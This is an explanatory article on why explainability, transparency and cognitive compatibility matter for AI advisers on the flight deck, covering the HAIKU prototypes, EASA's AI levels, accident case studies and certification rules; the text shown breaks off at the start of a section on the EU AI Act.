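# Explainability, transparency and cognitive compatibility as safety requirements for human–AI teaming in aviation

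## AI advisers on the flight deck and the terms used to describe them

An AI advisory system on the flight deck gives pilots information, options or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. It might propose airports for a diversion, or point to the instrument that matters most in the seconds after a failure. The autopilots and warning systems that pilots have used for decades follow rules written by engineers. An AI adviser usually learns at least part of its behaviour from data, and even its developers can struggle to say why a given input led to a given recommendation. Regulators and specialists in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) therefore ask whether a pilot can understand and check the advice in the time available, as well as how often it is right. The system's explainability, transparency and cognitive compatibility (the fit between what it presents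 and how its user perceives and reasons) all affect whether the pilot can do this.

### Two prototypes from the HAIKU project

HAIKU is a European research project on teamwork between people and AI in aviation. In its first 18 months it drew up 17 concepts for intelligent assistants, according to the project's official report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) describes six use cases that the project took up, two of them in the cockpit.

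One cockpit prototype, FOCUS (Flight Operational Companion for Unexpected Situations), addresses startle, a very fast defensive reaction that a bird strike or system failure can set off. Duchevet, Vo and colleagues (2024) warn in *FOCUS* that this reaction can partly or totally incapacitate a pilot. According to Kirwan, the disruption usually lasts about 20 seconds. The designers had in mind pilots flying alone, who have no colleague to take over during that time.

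FOCUS records the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance, and detects startle from these readings with a machine learning model (extreme gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees). It also uses an eye tracker to compare where the pilot is looking with where they should be looking, given the standard operating procedure for the emergency and the current state of the aircraft. If the two differ, it highlights the neglected parameter on the display, such as vertical speed. Once the pilot has looked there, it moves on to the next item, which it highlights only if the pilot doesn't look there unaided. A pilot who feels back in control can switch FOCUS off.

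Airline pilots have flown with FOCUS in two real-time simulations of a lightning strike. According to Kirwan's high-level summary, the system helped startled pilots quickly regain their grasp of the situation and control of the aircraft.

The other prototype, COMBI, helps with a slower problem, finding a new airport to land at. Suppose a thunderstorm closes both the destination and the planned alternate. According to Kirwan, the crew may then need 12 to 15 minutes to find somewhere suitable. They have to consider the remaining fuel, whether the runway suits the aircraft, whether the airline has a maintenance or ground-handling contract there, and how passengers will reach their original destination. COMBI suggests up to three reachable airports in less than a minute. Its developers trained it by supervised learning (on examples labelled with the right answer). The crew picks one of the airports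 and can query the selection on several parameters.

A crew that has spent 12 minutes comparing airports knows why it prefers the one it chose. When a system produces a list in 50 seconds, the crew knows the reasons only if the system supplies them or the crew uses the saved time to reconstruct them. With FOCUS, a startled pilot cannot study a rationale, so the highlight has to make sense at a glance. It has a fair chance of doing so because it follows a procedure the pilot already knows.

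### How far such systems had got by December 2026

The cockpit advisers with published results come from research projects, and some have advanced further than the HAIKU prototypes. In the JARVIS project, the German Aerospace Center, DLR, tested a digital assistant with pilots in a simulator. The tests covered three phases of flight and, according to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, were meant to measure the assistant's effect on situational awareness, workload and decision-making. The DARWIN project tested its "Introductory Digital Co-Pilot" in flight. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes several flights with people on board and simulated emergencies. DLR reports in *DARWIN* that the trials confirmed a lower workload and better situation awareness, but DLR is a partner in the project, so this is not an independent assessment.

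In September 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) held a contest for AI systems at a conference in Cologne. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that FOR-DEC AI, a commercial entry from Kairós Aeroespacial, was among the ten finalists from 50 submissions. The software helps a crew organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain, and the company says that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

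The certification status of these systems is less clear. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, said that the agency's framework would allow it to certify a first AI system for assisting a human operator in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). He was describing what the framework would permit, not a certificate already issued. Almost two years later, an EASA (2026) paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities still listed aircrew assistance among the applications being explored. The general rules were also unfinished. EASA had published its first proposal in November 2025, and AVweb found in September 2026 that the agency had not yet answered the comments.

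Kirwan lists only the simplest category, machine learning support, as already existing, and wrote in 2025 that no AI-based system in civil aviation could share tasks with pilots autonomously, negotiate with them and act on its own initiative.

FOCUS and DARWIN face a further obstacle because both anticipate flights with fewer pilots. EASA has since finished its study of the safety risks of such flights. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* reports that the international pilots' federation, which has a stake in the matter, sees the result as a significant pause in the push for smaller crews.

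### The basic terms, in one cockpit

Most terms in this field describe either the pilot's understanding or the system's contribution to it. A hypothetical diversion adviser, simpler than COMBI, can illustrate them all. A storm has closed the destination, and the adviser lists airport A above airport B.

*Situation awareness* means perceiving what matters in the situation, understanding it and anticipating how it will develop. The captain must not only read the fuel quantity but also realise that the headwind has reduced the reserve and foresee that B will be out of reach in ten minutes.

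A *mental model* is a person's working understanding of how a system behaves, used to predict what it will do next. The first officer may have learned in training that the adviser ranks the nearest suitable runway first. If the adviser also gives weight to maintenance contracts, it will eventually rank a more distant airport first, and the first officer's prediction will fail. The first officer can have excellent situation awareness at that moment but an inaccurate mental model of the adviser.

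*Explainability* is a property of the system. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines it as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how an application produces its results. EASA uses "explanation" for the information itself. In the example, the explanation might be a line beside the list: "A above B: crosswind at B exceeds the limit for this aircraft."

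*Transparency* is broader and means the degree to which the user can see the system's state, purpose, reasoning, limits and likely next actions. The adviser is fairly transparent if its page shows when it last received weather data, which factors it uses, what conditions it cannot handle and when it will next refresh the list.

A system can be explainable without being transparent, or the reverse, although writers often treat the two as one. EASA's September 2026 paper puts them in a single row of a table, as the information that people need to understand a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs. If the adviser's page shows all of this except the reasons for its ranking, the crew can see a great deal about the adviser but not why it ranked A above B today. In the opposite case, the line about the crosswind correctly reports what produced the ranking, but nothing on the page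 shows that the weather feed stopped 40 minutes ago. The crew then has a good explanation of an output it should not trust, so a reason on the screen does not prove that the crew can see everything it needs.

*Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the adviser ranks airport A first, but A's runway has closed and only the crew has received the notice. A crew that rejects A and accepts the adviser's sound second choice is relying on the adviser appropriately. Flying to A because the adviser ranked it first would be *overreliance*. Rejecting the whole list because of one error would also be inappropriate, since the second choice was sound.

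### Explanations for pilots and explanations for engineers

What an explanation should contain depends heavily on who needs it. EASA names four groups: people who develop AI applications, people who approve them, people who work with them in operation, and people who analyse afterwards what an application did, such as maintenance staff and accident investigators. In EASA's account, developers, certifiers and investigators all want a very detailed view of the inner workings so that they can trace causes from input to output, find biases in the data, and locate the regions where the model performs badly. Flight crews and air traffic controllers want explanations that suit the operation. EASA lists their needs as trust, anticipating what the AI will do, and understanding its actions and decisions.

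EASA calls the explainability that pilots need *operational explainability* and the kind that engineers and investigators need *development and post-operational explainability*. Its short descriptions of the two are worded similarly, and the main addition to the operational one is timing. An investigator can spend months on a recorded startle event from FOCUS, working out whether heart rate or skin conductance was decisive in the model's output. The pilot needs to know that vertical speed needs attention now. A plot of how much each sensor contributed would be accurate but useless in the cockpit. Conversely, a phrase that satisfies a crew may give an engineer no information about whether the model will behave the same way tomorrow.

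### EASA's levels of AI

How much a pilot needs to understand also depends on what the system may do without the pilot's approval. EASA classifies applications by how they divide decisions and actions between person and machine. Its 2024 paper defines three levels, each with two parts, and EASA has since added Level 0.

| Level | Division of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: non-decisional information automation | The system gathers and analyses information; no end user deals with it directly, and it has no link to a decision | Software that sorts sensor data in the background |
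| 1A: human augmentation | The system supports what the person perceives and understands; the person decides and acts | Visual landing guidance |
| 1B: cognitive assistance | The system helps the person to choose a decision or action; the person decides and acts | Voice recognition that suggests a radio frequency |
| 2A: cooperation | The system carries out tasks in a predefined division of work; the person can override it | A tower assistant that sequences runway traffic |
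| 2B: collaboration | Person and system share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they go; the person can override it | The system manages speed in a descent while the pilot manages attitude and trim |
| 3A: safeguarded automation | The system decides and acts; a person safeguards it | A cargo drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | The system decides and acts without supervision | The same drone with no supervisor |

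The examples for Levels 1A and 1B follow AIN (2024), the tower assistant example comes from Kirwan, and the shared descent example comes from EASA. The examples for Levels 0 and 3 are only illustrations.

EASA distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps the user accomplish the user's own goal. The division of tasks is fixed in advance, the system reports its decisions and actions, and neither shared situation awareness nor rich communication is necessary. In collaboration, the user and the system work jointly on a shared goal and can change strategy and reassign tasks in real time, so communication becomes essential. The full set of tasks that the system may take on is still fixed, but the tasks it holds at a given moment can change during the flight. EASA adds that a machine has only a "situation representation", not situation awareness in the proper sense,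 and that the agency uses the familiar term for ease of reading.

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment in June 2026, which extends the paper to Level 3 and more AI techniques. The table's wording for Level 0 comes from EASA's September 2026 paper. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog guide to the proposed issue, puts the boundary between Levels 0 and 1 at direct contact with an end user. It also gives "human-AI teaming" as another name for Level 2B alone, whereas the 2024 paper used the phrase for all of Level 2. These papers are non-binding guidance.

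People can still disagree about how to classify a real system. Kirwan places COMBI at 2A/2B because the crew can negotiate with it to some degree. But EASA distinguishes Level 1 from Level 2 mainly by how decisions are put into effect, and at Level 1 the user takes every decision and carries out every action. As Kirwan describes it, COMBI suggests airports and answers queries, and the crew chooses. By EASA's criterion, that looks like Level 1B, even if the exchange is conversational. FOCUS also stays within Level 1, because highlighting something on a display doesn't move any control surface, though its role is somewhere between improving the crew's perception and influencing their choice.

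Advisory systems belong mainly at Level 1B, and the higher levels are relevant to them only where they change the need for explanation. The tower assistant in the table, for example, proposes a new landing order and puts it into effect if the controller does nothing for a short period. The controller therefore has to understand the reasons for the new order within that period, whereas a Level 1B adviser can wait until the pilot has understood its reasons.

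## Why advice that pilots cannot check is treated as a hazard

An advisory system cannot damage an aircraft by itself, because nothing happens until a pilot acts on the advice. Its designers can therefore argue that an occasional wrong answer is tolerable, since the crew will notice it and do something else. They would make that argument in the safety case, the documented reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. It works only if the crew is able to notice. The reasoning behind treating uncheckable advice as a hazard has three premises and a conclusion:

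1. The safety case depends on the pilot to catch wrong advice.
2. To catch it in the time available, the pilot needs information about the system's goal, the inputs it used, its reasoning and its limits.
3. Neither the display nor the pilot's training supplies that information.
4. The safety case therefore includes a barrier that does not exist, and the aircraft is less safe than the case claims.

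The first premise fits most of the cockpit advisers now under development. Kirwan writes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that people will almost certainly monitor AI outputs in the medium term, because the systems suffer from biased data and behave badly in unusual cases. Manufacturers of conventional equipment already rely on pilots in a similar way. American guidance lets them assume that pilots will respond appropriately to failures, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). To make that assumption, manufacturers must show, among other things, that the controls and warnings minimize crew errors.

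The second premise is easier to dispute, since a crew can sometimes see that advice is wrong without knowing anything about the system. Pilots who have a notice that a runway is closed need no explanation to reject that airport. But many errors look just like sound advice. Suppose a diversion adviser ranks airport C first. It may have ranked the airports to save passengers' connections, when someone on board has had a stroke and the crew wants the nearest hospital. The fuel figure may date from before a leak began. The software may have compared runway lengths without allowing for standing water, or its training data may have contained no airports at that altitude. The screen shows "C" in all four cases. The crew could find the error by redoing the whole comparison, but that would take up the time the adviser was meant to save.

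Whether the third premise is true depends on the system. Pilots learn how conventional automation works largely in training. Kirwan thinks that when an AI system's calculations are opaque, no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow its reasoning unless the system also provides some explanation.

The chance that wrong advice gets through is the chance that the advice is wrong multiplied by the chance that the crew fails to catch it. In a hypothetical example, an adviser gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 uses, and its safety case assumes that crews catch 99 in 100 of these errors. Dangerous advice would then get through once in a million uses. If crews caught only half of the errors, the same software's dangerous advice would get through once in 20,000 uses, or fifty times as often. The crew's catch rate therefore needs evidence as much as the software's error rate does.

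### Who answers for the advice

The pilot in command remains responsible for the flight whatever the software recommended. Amy Pritchett, head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University, discussed the American version of this rule in a conference talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). A pilot can delegate authority to an automated system and take it back, Pritchett explained, but cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome. Pritchett thinks current designs make this a poor arrangement because they require people to watch for rare failures, which people do poorly, and then to take over instantly in situations they seldom practise.

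The European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) draw a condition from the same rule in their joint position paper, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. As long as pilots remain accountable for decisions made with AI, they must have a matching degree of control, understanding and authority. The associations also worry that if the division of liability between pilot and system becomes unclear, people may act to shift liability instead of making the best decision. A captain might divert to the airport at the top of the system's list because that choice would be easier to defend at an inquiry than a personal judgement.

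Pilots already answer for flights that depend on things they can't assess, such as the software inside an engine controller. Specialists assess that software beforehand, and the safety case relies on their work, so nobody expects a pilot to spot a subtle error in it. But it is hard to justify naming the pilot as the safeguard against a wrong recommendation while withholding what the pilot would need to recognise one. Accountability makes people more careful, which helps only when they have information they can check.

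The associations therefore also demand that investigators be able to reconstruct reliably what the system showed the operator at any given moment. Without such a record, nobody can say afterwards whether the crew had a fair chance of catching the error.

### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes

A safety assessment of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond in a way that they did not. The software at fault was conventional automation, not AI, and it moved a control surface instead of advising anyone. The case is comparable to an AI adviser only in that a safety assessment of either can make wrong assumptions about how pilots will respond.

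Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) because the aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. MCAS worked in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Two sensors measured the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If either sensor read above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

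Boeing classified an unintended activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that this rating assumed pilots would readily recognise the movement, act at once to counter it, and follow a procedure they had memorised. Boeing assessed the hazard with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor failure that might cause it. The pilots therefore faced none of the other effects of a false sensor reading, such as a shaking control column and warnings that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed. On the accident flights, these effects accompanied the stabiliser's movement, and the pilots had to diagnose the fault using information it had corrupted.

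Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. MCAS, an automated flight-control function, moved the stabiliser to push the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew fully countered all but the last few inputs. According to FlightGlobal's coverage of the Indonesian inquiry, neither the aircraft's manuals nor its pilot training mentioned MCAS. The inquiry's final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), as quoted by The Independent, says this omission made it difficult for the crew to diagnose problems and apply the corrective procedures.

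Better information could plausibly have changed the outcome of this flight. The best evidence is the previous flight, when a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. That captain moved two cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim, then moved them back. The problem returned almost immediately, so he cut the trim out again and the crew trimmed manually for the rest of the flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped to disable the system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). These pilots didn't know about MCAS either. They found by experiment, with the off-duty pilot's help, roughly what a page in the manual could have explained. So a crew could survive without the explanation, but the safety assessment was based on the assumption that every crew would respond correctly and at once.

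The Lion Air 610 crew may also have been unaware of the previous flight's problems. FlightGlobal reports that the inquiry suggested this because the crew did not discuss them.

Investigators found a series of factors, however, and no manual would have repaired the sensor. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) lists shortcomings in design and certification, along with maintenance problems and pilot errors. Another warning light would not necessarily have helped either. The NTSB was concerned that the crews had too many alerts at once and no tool for identifying the most effective response. It compared them with the crew of Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in 2009, who received one failure message after another but could not connect them to the right procedure.

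The second crash, of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killed all 157 people on board and suggests that information alone may not have been enough. Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches, and the flight data are consistent with their having used them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the switches were no longer in the cutout position. MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

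Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. According to Flightradar24, the Ethiopian final report gives MCAS activation alone as the probable cause. The French investigation bureau, BEA (2023), accepted that MCAS played a part but wanted more analysis of the crew's performance before it activated. Better training might have helped the crew in that period, but it could not have removed a design that let one bad sensor trigger the same dangerous movement repeatedly.

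Boeing updated the manuals and pilot training, and altered MCAS so that both sensors must agree before it activates. If MCAS does respond to a false reading, it now acts only once, and its action is limited so that pilots can override it with the control column. These changes to MCAS protect even a crew that never diagnoses the fault. Similarly, a designer of an AI adviser who can remove a dangerous error should do so before asking whether an explanation would help the pilot notice it.

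### Asiana flight 214

Boeing had left a function out of the 737 MAX manuals. The crew of Asiana flight 214 knew about their autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, but misunderstood what it was doing. Their Boeing 777 struck a seawall at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and three of the 291 passengers died.

The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode to descend faster. Because the aircraft was below the altitude selected on the panel, the autopilot started a climb instead. The pilot disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noticed the change.

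A better description of the system could have made this error less likely. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training contributed to the accident by inadequately describing the complexities of the autothrottle and the related autopilot system. With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors (the guidance cues on their displays) returns the autothrottle to a mode that controls speed. Some crews did this informally, but the 777 manuals did not mention it, according to NTSB investigators' slides. On flight 214 the two flight directors were never off at the same time, so the autothrottle stayed in HOLD.

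The crew could have seen that they were too slow without understanding the autothrottle, because their displays showed the airspeed. At about 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with the engines at idle, and it did not meet the criteria for continuing the approach. The monitoring pilot did not say "speed" until 90 feet. The NTSB's probable cause included the crew's mismanagement of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to go around. It listed the documentation among the contributing factors. An explanation of the mode might have come too late for pilots who were not watching the speed. A plain alert that nothing was controlling the speed would have had a better chance of helping them. Such an alert is close to Pritchett's demand that automation should recognise its limits and ask for help.

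### Collision-avoidance commands and the Überlingen accident

Pilots obey one cockpit system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), without an explanation. TCAS first announces nearby traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a resolution advisory, which despite its name is a command to climb or descend. The pilot should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. Aviation's experience suggests that questioning these commands is more dangerous than obeying them, so TCAS seems to be an exception to the principle that unexplained advice is a hazard.

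On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 approached each other at the same level near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain complied. The Tupolev's crew, already descending, kept following the controller's instruction, although the copilot questioned it twice. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

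Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) that a crew must follow a TCAS resolution advisory without delay. The investigators accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final say, but here the pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give." Asking the controller for clarification could use up the time needed for the manoeuvre. The commands to the two aircraft are also complementary, so they work only if both crews obey. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew followed a further command to descend faster, but the vertical gap shrank because the Tupolev was descending too.

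This is a good argument for obeying TCAS, but it does not refute the case against uncheckable advisers, because the first premise of that case does not apply to TCAS. The safety of TCAS does not depend on a pilot judging whether "climb" is the right answer, and the BFU criticised international rules because they left room for such judgement. The exception it recommended keeping was for commands that would endanger the aircraft. TCAS can work like this because it uses fixed logic to choose among a handful of vertical manoeuvres. Choosing a diversion is a much more open problem, and the crew may have relevant information that the adviser lacks.

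The accident also shows that pilots need some understanding of a system in order to obey it. When the Tupolev crew decided to keep descending, they did not take into account that the other aircraft had very probably received the opposite of their own TCAS command. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and they had been unable to practise with TCAS because their simulators lacked the equipment. The investigators found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The crew lacked knowledge of how the whole system worked, which they needed to learn in a classroom or simulator well before the flight.

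### Reliability, persuasion and lack of time

A sceptic can generalise from TCAS that an adviser need not explain itself if it is right often enough. Passengers would presumably prefer an opaque adviser that is almost never wrong to one that explains itself clearly but errs every week. The sceptic is right where a manufacturer can prove sufficient reliability without counting on the pilot to catch errors. The pilot's check is then unnecessary as a barrier, and the argument for explainability doesn't apply.

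It is hard to prove that advice is safe to follow unchecked, because a system's average performance over thousands of ordinary diversions is weak evidence of how it will perform in an unusual one, when a crew most needs help. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study concerned mainly with military operations, warns that AI systems may meet situations they were not trained for, and that some learning systems change over time. ECA and IFALPA point to systems that stop responding at the limits of their specified conditions, or invent a solution without making this clear to the user. According to Pritchett, technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights. Crews usually deal with them quietly, which is some evidence of the value of human checking. Reliability figures are still useful to pilots, since a review cited by the National Academies found that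 such information helps people decide how far to rely on automation.

A more difficult objection is that explanations can do harm. According to the National Academies, explanations raise trust at the risk of overreliance, even when they contain no meaningful new information. Their style can also affect trust. Users may trust an adviser that talks "like a pilot" as they would trust a pilot, whatever it tells them. A line such as "C offers the best balance of safety and convenience" would make wrong advice harder to reject.

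A message should count as an explanation only if it gives pilots information that would let them discover an error, which merely endorsing the advice does not do. For example, "Fuel data 11 minutes old" lets the crew check the data against the gauge. Some evidence supports this distinction. In work by Mercado and colleagues that the National Academies describe, showing users an agent's reasoning raised their rate of correctly rejecting its advice by 12%, and adding its uncertainty raised it by a further 14%. That work did not test airline pilots, however, and a designer who claims safety credit for an explanation should have to show that pilots reject more of the wrong advice when they see the explanation.

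The National Academies accept that people generally can't absorb long explanations under high workload. In their view, explanations in fast-moving situations mainly improve the user's mental model for next time, while decisions in the moment depend on what the display shows about the system's current state. Some researchers go further and would move most of the explanatory information into training, briefings and debriefings. Pritchett gives the example of a pilot who tells the other in advance that the speed will come down if they hit turbulence, so that neither has to explain the change when it happens.

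Lack of time is a reason to give pilots information earlier and in smaller amounts. But if a system's reasoning is too opaque to convey in training and the emergency is too short for an explanation, the pilot cannot check its advice at either stage. Better-written explanations would not solve this. The designer can either narrow the system's job until the pilot can check its advice at a glance, or prove that the system is safe without the pilot's help.

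### What the pilots' associations want

ECA and IFALPA argue that trust in AI should result from transparency, thorough certification, understanding and training. They reject the idea that regulators or manufacturers should set out to create it, and say that fostering trust as a "branding exercise" would be inappropriate and would make the systems less effective and less safe. They also think trust should have limits, and want pilots to know how a system works and where it fails, and to challenge its outputs when necessary.

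In their position paper, the associations therefore say that an AI system should offer the pilot options and never a fixed outcome, show how it selected them, and state how confident it is in each. The pilot should choose an option, or none, and be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. The associations consider AI unsuitable for use on board aircraft if it is a "black box", meaning that people cannot understand or trace its inputs, processing and decisions. They also want AI to meet the same certification standard as any other aviation system.

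The associations represent the people whose authority is at stake, so they can be expected to favour keeping pilots in charge. Most of their argument is sound regardless of that motive, because it follows from the pilot's responsibility and the need to catch errors. But the rule about options is too broad. A TCAS resolution advisory is a fixed outcome, and a list of alternatives would not have helped the crews over Überlingen. If an AI system ever took over such a function, the rule would forbid the one arrangement that the BFU considered safe.

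### Where the argument applies

The argument applies to an AI adviser if its safety case counts the pilot's judgement as a safeguard, wrong advice could contribute to an accident, and the pilot has no other quick way to tell that the advice is wrong. A diversion adviser like COMBI fits this description well. Its recommendations depend on many factors at once, and a crew has at least a few minutes to examine them.

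FOCUS is a less clear case. When it highlights vertical speed, the pilot can look at the instrument to see whether it needs attention, but can't easily tell whether something else needs attention more. To address that error, the safety case would have to rely on the underlying emergency procedure, software testing, or a second pilot if there is one.

This argument does not apply to command systems like TCAS, which have a proven record and a clear rule that pilots must obey them, or to software whose errors cannot affect the flight. A manufacturer could try to have an opaque adviser treated as a command system by telling pilots always to follow it. The manufacturer would then have to remove from the safety case every claim that pilots will catch mistakes, and show that the system is safe enough on its own.

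## What the rules require and how binding they are

A manufacturer that relies on pilots to catch wrong advice must convince a certification authority that they can. Suppose a company wants to install a diversion adviser in a large European airliner. The adviser ranks airports and the crew chooses one, so it is classed as Level 1B. EASA's most detailed material on explanations is not yet legally binding, so the company (the "applicant" to regulators) must start with an older rule that EASA wrote for conventional equipment.

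### The flight-deck rule, CS 25.1302

EASA added CS 25.1302 to its certification specifications for large aeroplanes in 2007. These technical standards are not laws, but they become mandatory for a project when EASA includes them in the project's certification basis, the list of requirements that the aircraft has to meet. EASA publishes CS 25.1302 with guidance, AMC 25.1302, which describes an "acceptable means of compliance". An applicant may show compliance another way if EASA approves it.

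The rule covers installed equipment that pilots use from their normal seats to operate the aircraft. An app on a pilot's tablet would generally come under the rules for air operations instead. The applicant must show that trained crews can safely perform the tasks for which the equipment is intended, both with that equipment alone and in combination with the rest of the flight deck. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which includes the text of the neighbouring CS 25.1302 and its guidance, sets four requirements:

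- (a) The crew must have the controls and information that the task needs.
- (b) Controls and information must be clear, precise enough for the task, and accessible in a way that suits its urgency. Where safety depends on it, they must also make the crew aware of the effects of their own actions.
- (c) The equipment's behaviour, as far as it matters to the operation, must be predictable and unambiguous, and the crew must be able to intervene.
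- (d) As far as practicable, the equipment must let the crew manage the errors that can reasonably be expected when they use it.

The applicant first has to state what the adviser is for. EASA does not accept "enhance situation awareness" by itself, because very different displays do that. Its guidance suggests more specific questions, such as which decisions the crew will base on the system's information and what other information the designers assume the crew will use with it. If the applicant expects pilots to compare the adviser's fuel figure with the gauges, it has to write that down. EASA can then challenge the assumption before certification, as should have happened with Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

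Requirement (c) comes closest to explainability. According to the guidance, a qualified crew must be able to "know what the system is doing and why". But EASA explains this in terms of prediction. Pilots should remember enough about how the system responds to their actions and to changing situations to operate it safely. They don't need to know most of its internal logic, which, under the guidance, should be "transparent to them". "Transparent" here means that pilots shouldn't have to think about the logic, which is almost the opposite of the word's usual meaning in AI research.

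This division between behaviour and internal logic works for an autothrottle, because pilots can learn the modes and what triggers each one without knowing the code. It is harder to apply to an advisory system that has learned from data how to weigh fuel, weather and runway length. The weights are part of the system's internal logic, but they are also why it ranks airport A above airport B. An applicant could read the guidance as a requirement to show the weights or as permission to hide them.

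Requirement (d) covers errors that are partly due to the design, including the information on the display. Accepting a bad recommendation because the page gave no sign that its fuel data were old would seem to qualify. EASA lets the applicant deal with such errors in several ways:

- The crew can detect the error or recover from it.
- The effects are evident to the crew, and the aircraft can still fly and land safely.
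- Guards, interlocks or confirmation steps discourage the error.
- The system's logic or a fault-tolerant design prevents the effects.

A confirmation step would be a weak safeguard for a system that recommends diversion airports, because a pilot can confirm the wrong airport as easily as the right one. A system that does not rank airports when its fuel data is out of date would be much better.

The company also can't assume that training will make up for a confusing display. EASA notes that authorities sometimes accepted designs known to contribute to crew error because training or procedures were supposed to control the risk. It now considers this often inappropriate, but it doesn't hold equipment designers responsible for removing every risk. The applicant may assume a trained crew, but should document any novel features that could affect training or procedures.

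The amount of evidence EASA wants depends on how novel and complex the equipment is, and on how closely it interacts with other systems. The diversion adviser is novel by at least one of EASA's criteria, since it gives crews a new way to interact with a system. It also draws on weather, fuel and navigation data from elsewhere in the aircraft. EASA therefore advises applicants to involve the agency early, so that the two can agree which evaluations will earn "certification credit", meaning that they count as part of the proof of compliance.

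### Why EASA wants more from Level 1B

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA still considers CS 25.1302 and its guidance a valid initial framework for all of Level 1. For Level 1A it sees no need for anything more, because such a system does not fundamentally change how the crew works. Its example is a display that uses AI to improve detection of nearby traffic. Pilots would use it much as they use the existing display.

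From Level 1B, EASA wants specific guidance on explainability, and its first example is an assistant that provides the best diversion option. The assistant proposes an answer to a question the crew would otherwise have worked out themselves. The crew still have to exercise judgement, so EASA wants them to have enough explanation to use the answer in their decision.

The boundary between 1A and 1B depends on what the crew does with the output, not on how opaque the model is. A neural network that detects aircraft may be just as hard to understand as one that ranks airports. EASA's boundary still makes some sense, because a pilot in clear air can often check for traffic by looking outside but cannot check a ranking that way. In cloud, the pilot may be unable to check the traffic display either, so the protection has to come mainly from the engineering evidence for the detector.

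At higher levels, the purpose of the explanation changes as the division of work changes. At Level 2, it also has to support joint work, through feedback at 2A and negotiation at 2B, and EASA expects designers to balance its detail against the mental effort of processing it. The supervisor of a Level 3A system needs enough information to judge when to override it. At Level 3B, there is no user during the operation, so operational explainability is no longer needed.

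Only the explanations for users follow this pattern. EASA expects engineers and investigators to need explanations at every level, and expects the amount to depend mainly on how serious a failure could be. Even the traffic display at Level 1A would therefore need some explainability, but not necessarily on the pilot's screen.

EASA found that the EU's rules for air traffic services, by contrast, do not require developers to consider human factors when they design equipment. They do require a safety assessment of changes, including changes to the human part of the system. A company developing a tower assistant therefore has to rely more on voluntary material, such as the Human Performance Assessment Process from SESAR, the European air traffic research programme.

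EASA calls the objectives in its non-binding concept paper a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. But it may refer to the paper in a Certification Review Item, a document it uses to settle a specific issue in a certification project. An objective could therefore in practice become a condition for one applicant years before it becomes a general rule, so the company with the diversion adviser would be unwise to ignore the paper's objectives on the content, detail and timing of explanations.

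### How the EU AI Act reaches aviation

The EU's AI Act places its main requirements on "high-risk" systems, and two of its articles directly concern explanations. One of them, Article 13, requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers (the organisations or people using them) to interpret their output and use it appropriately, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 13 Transparency and Provision of Information to Deployers*.

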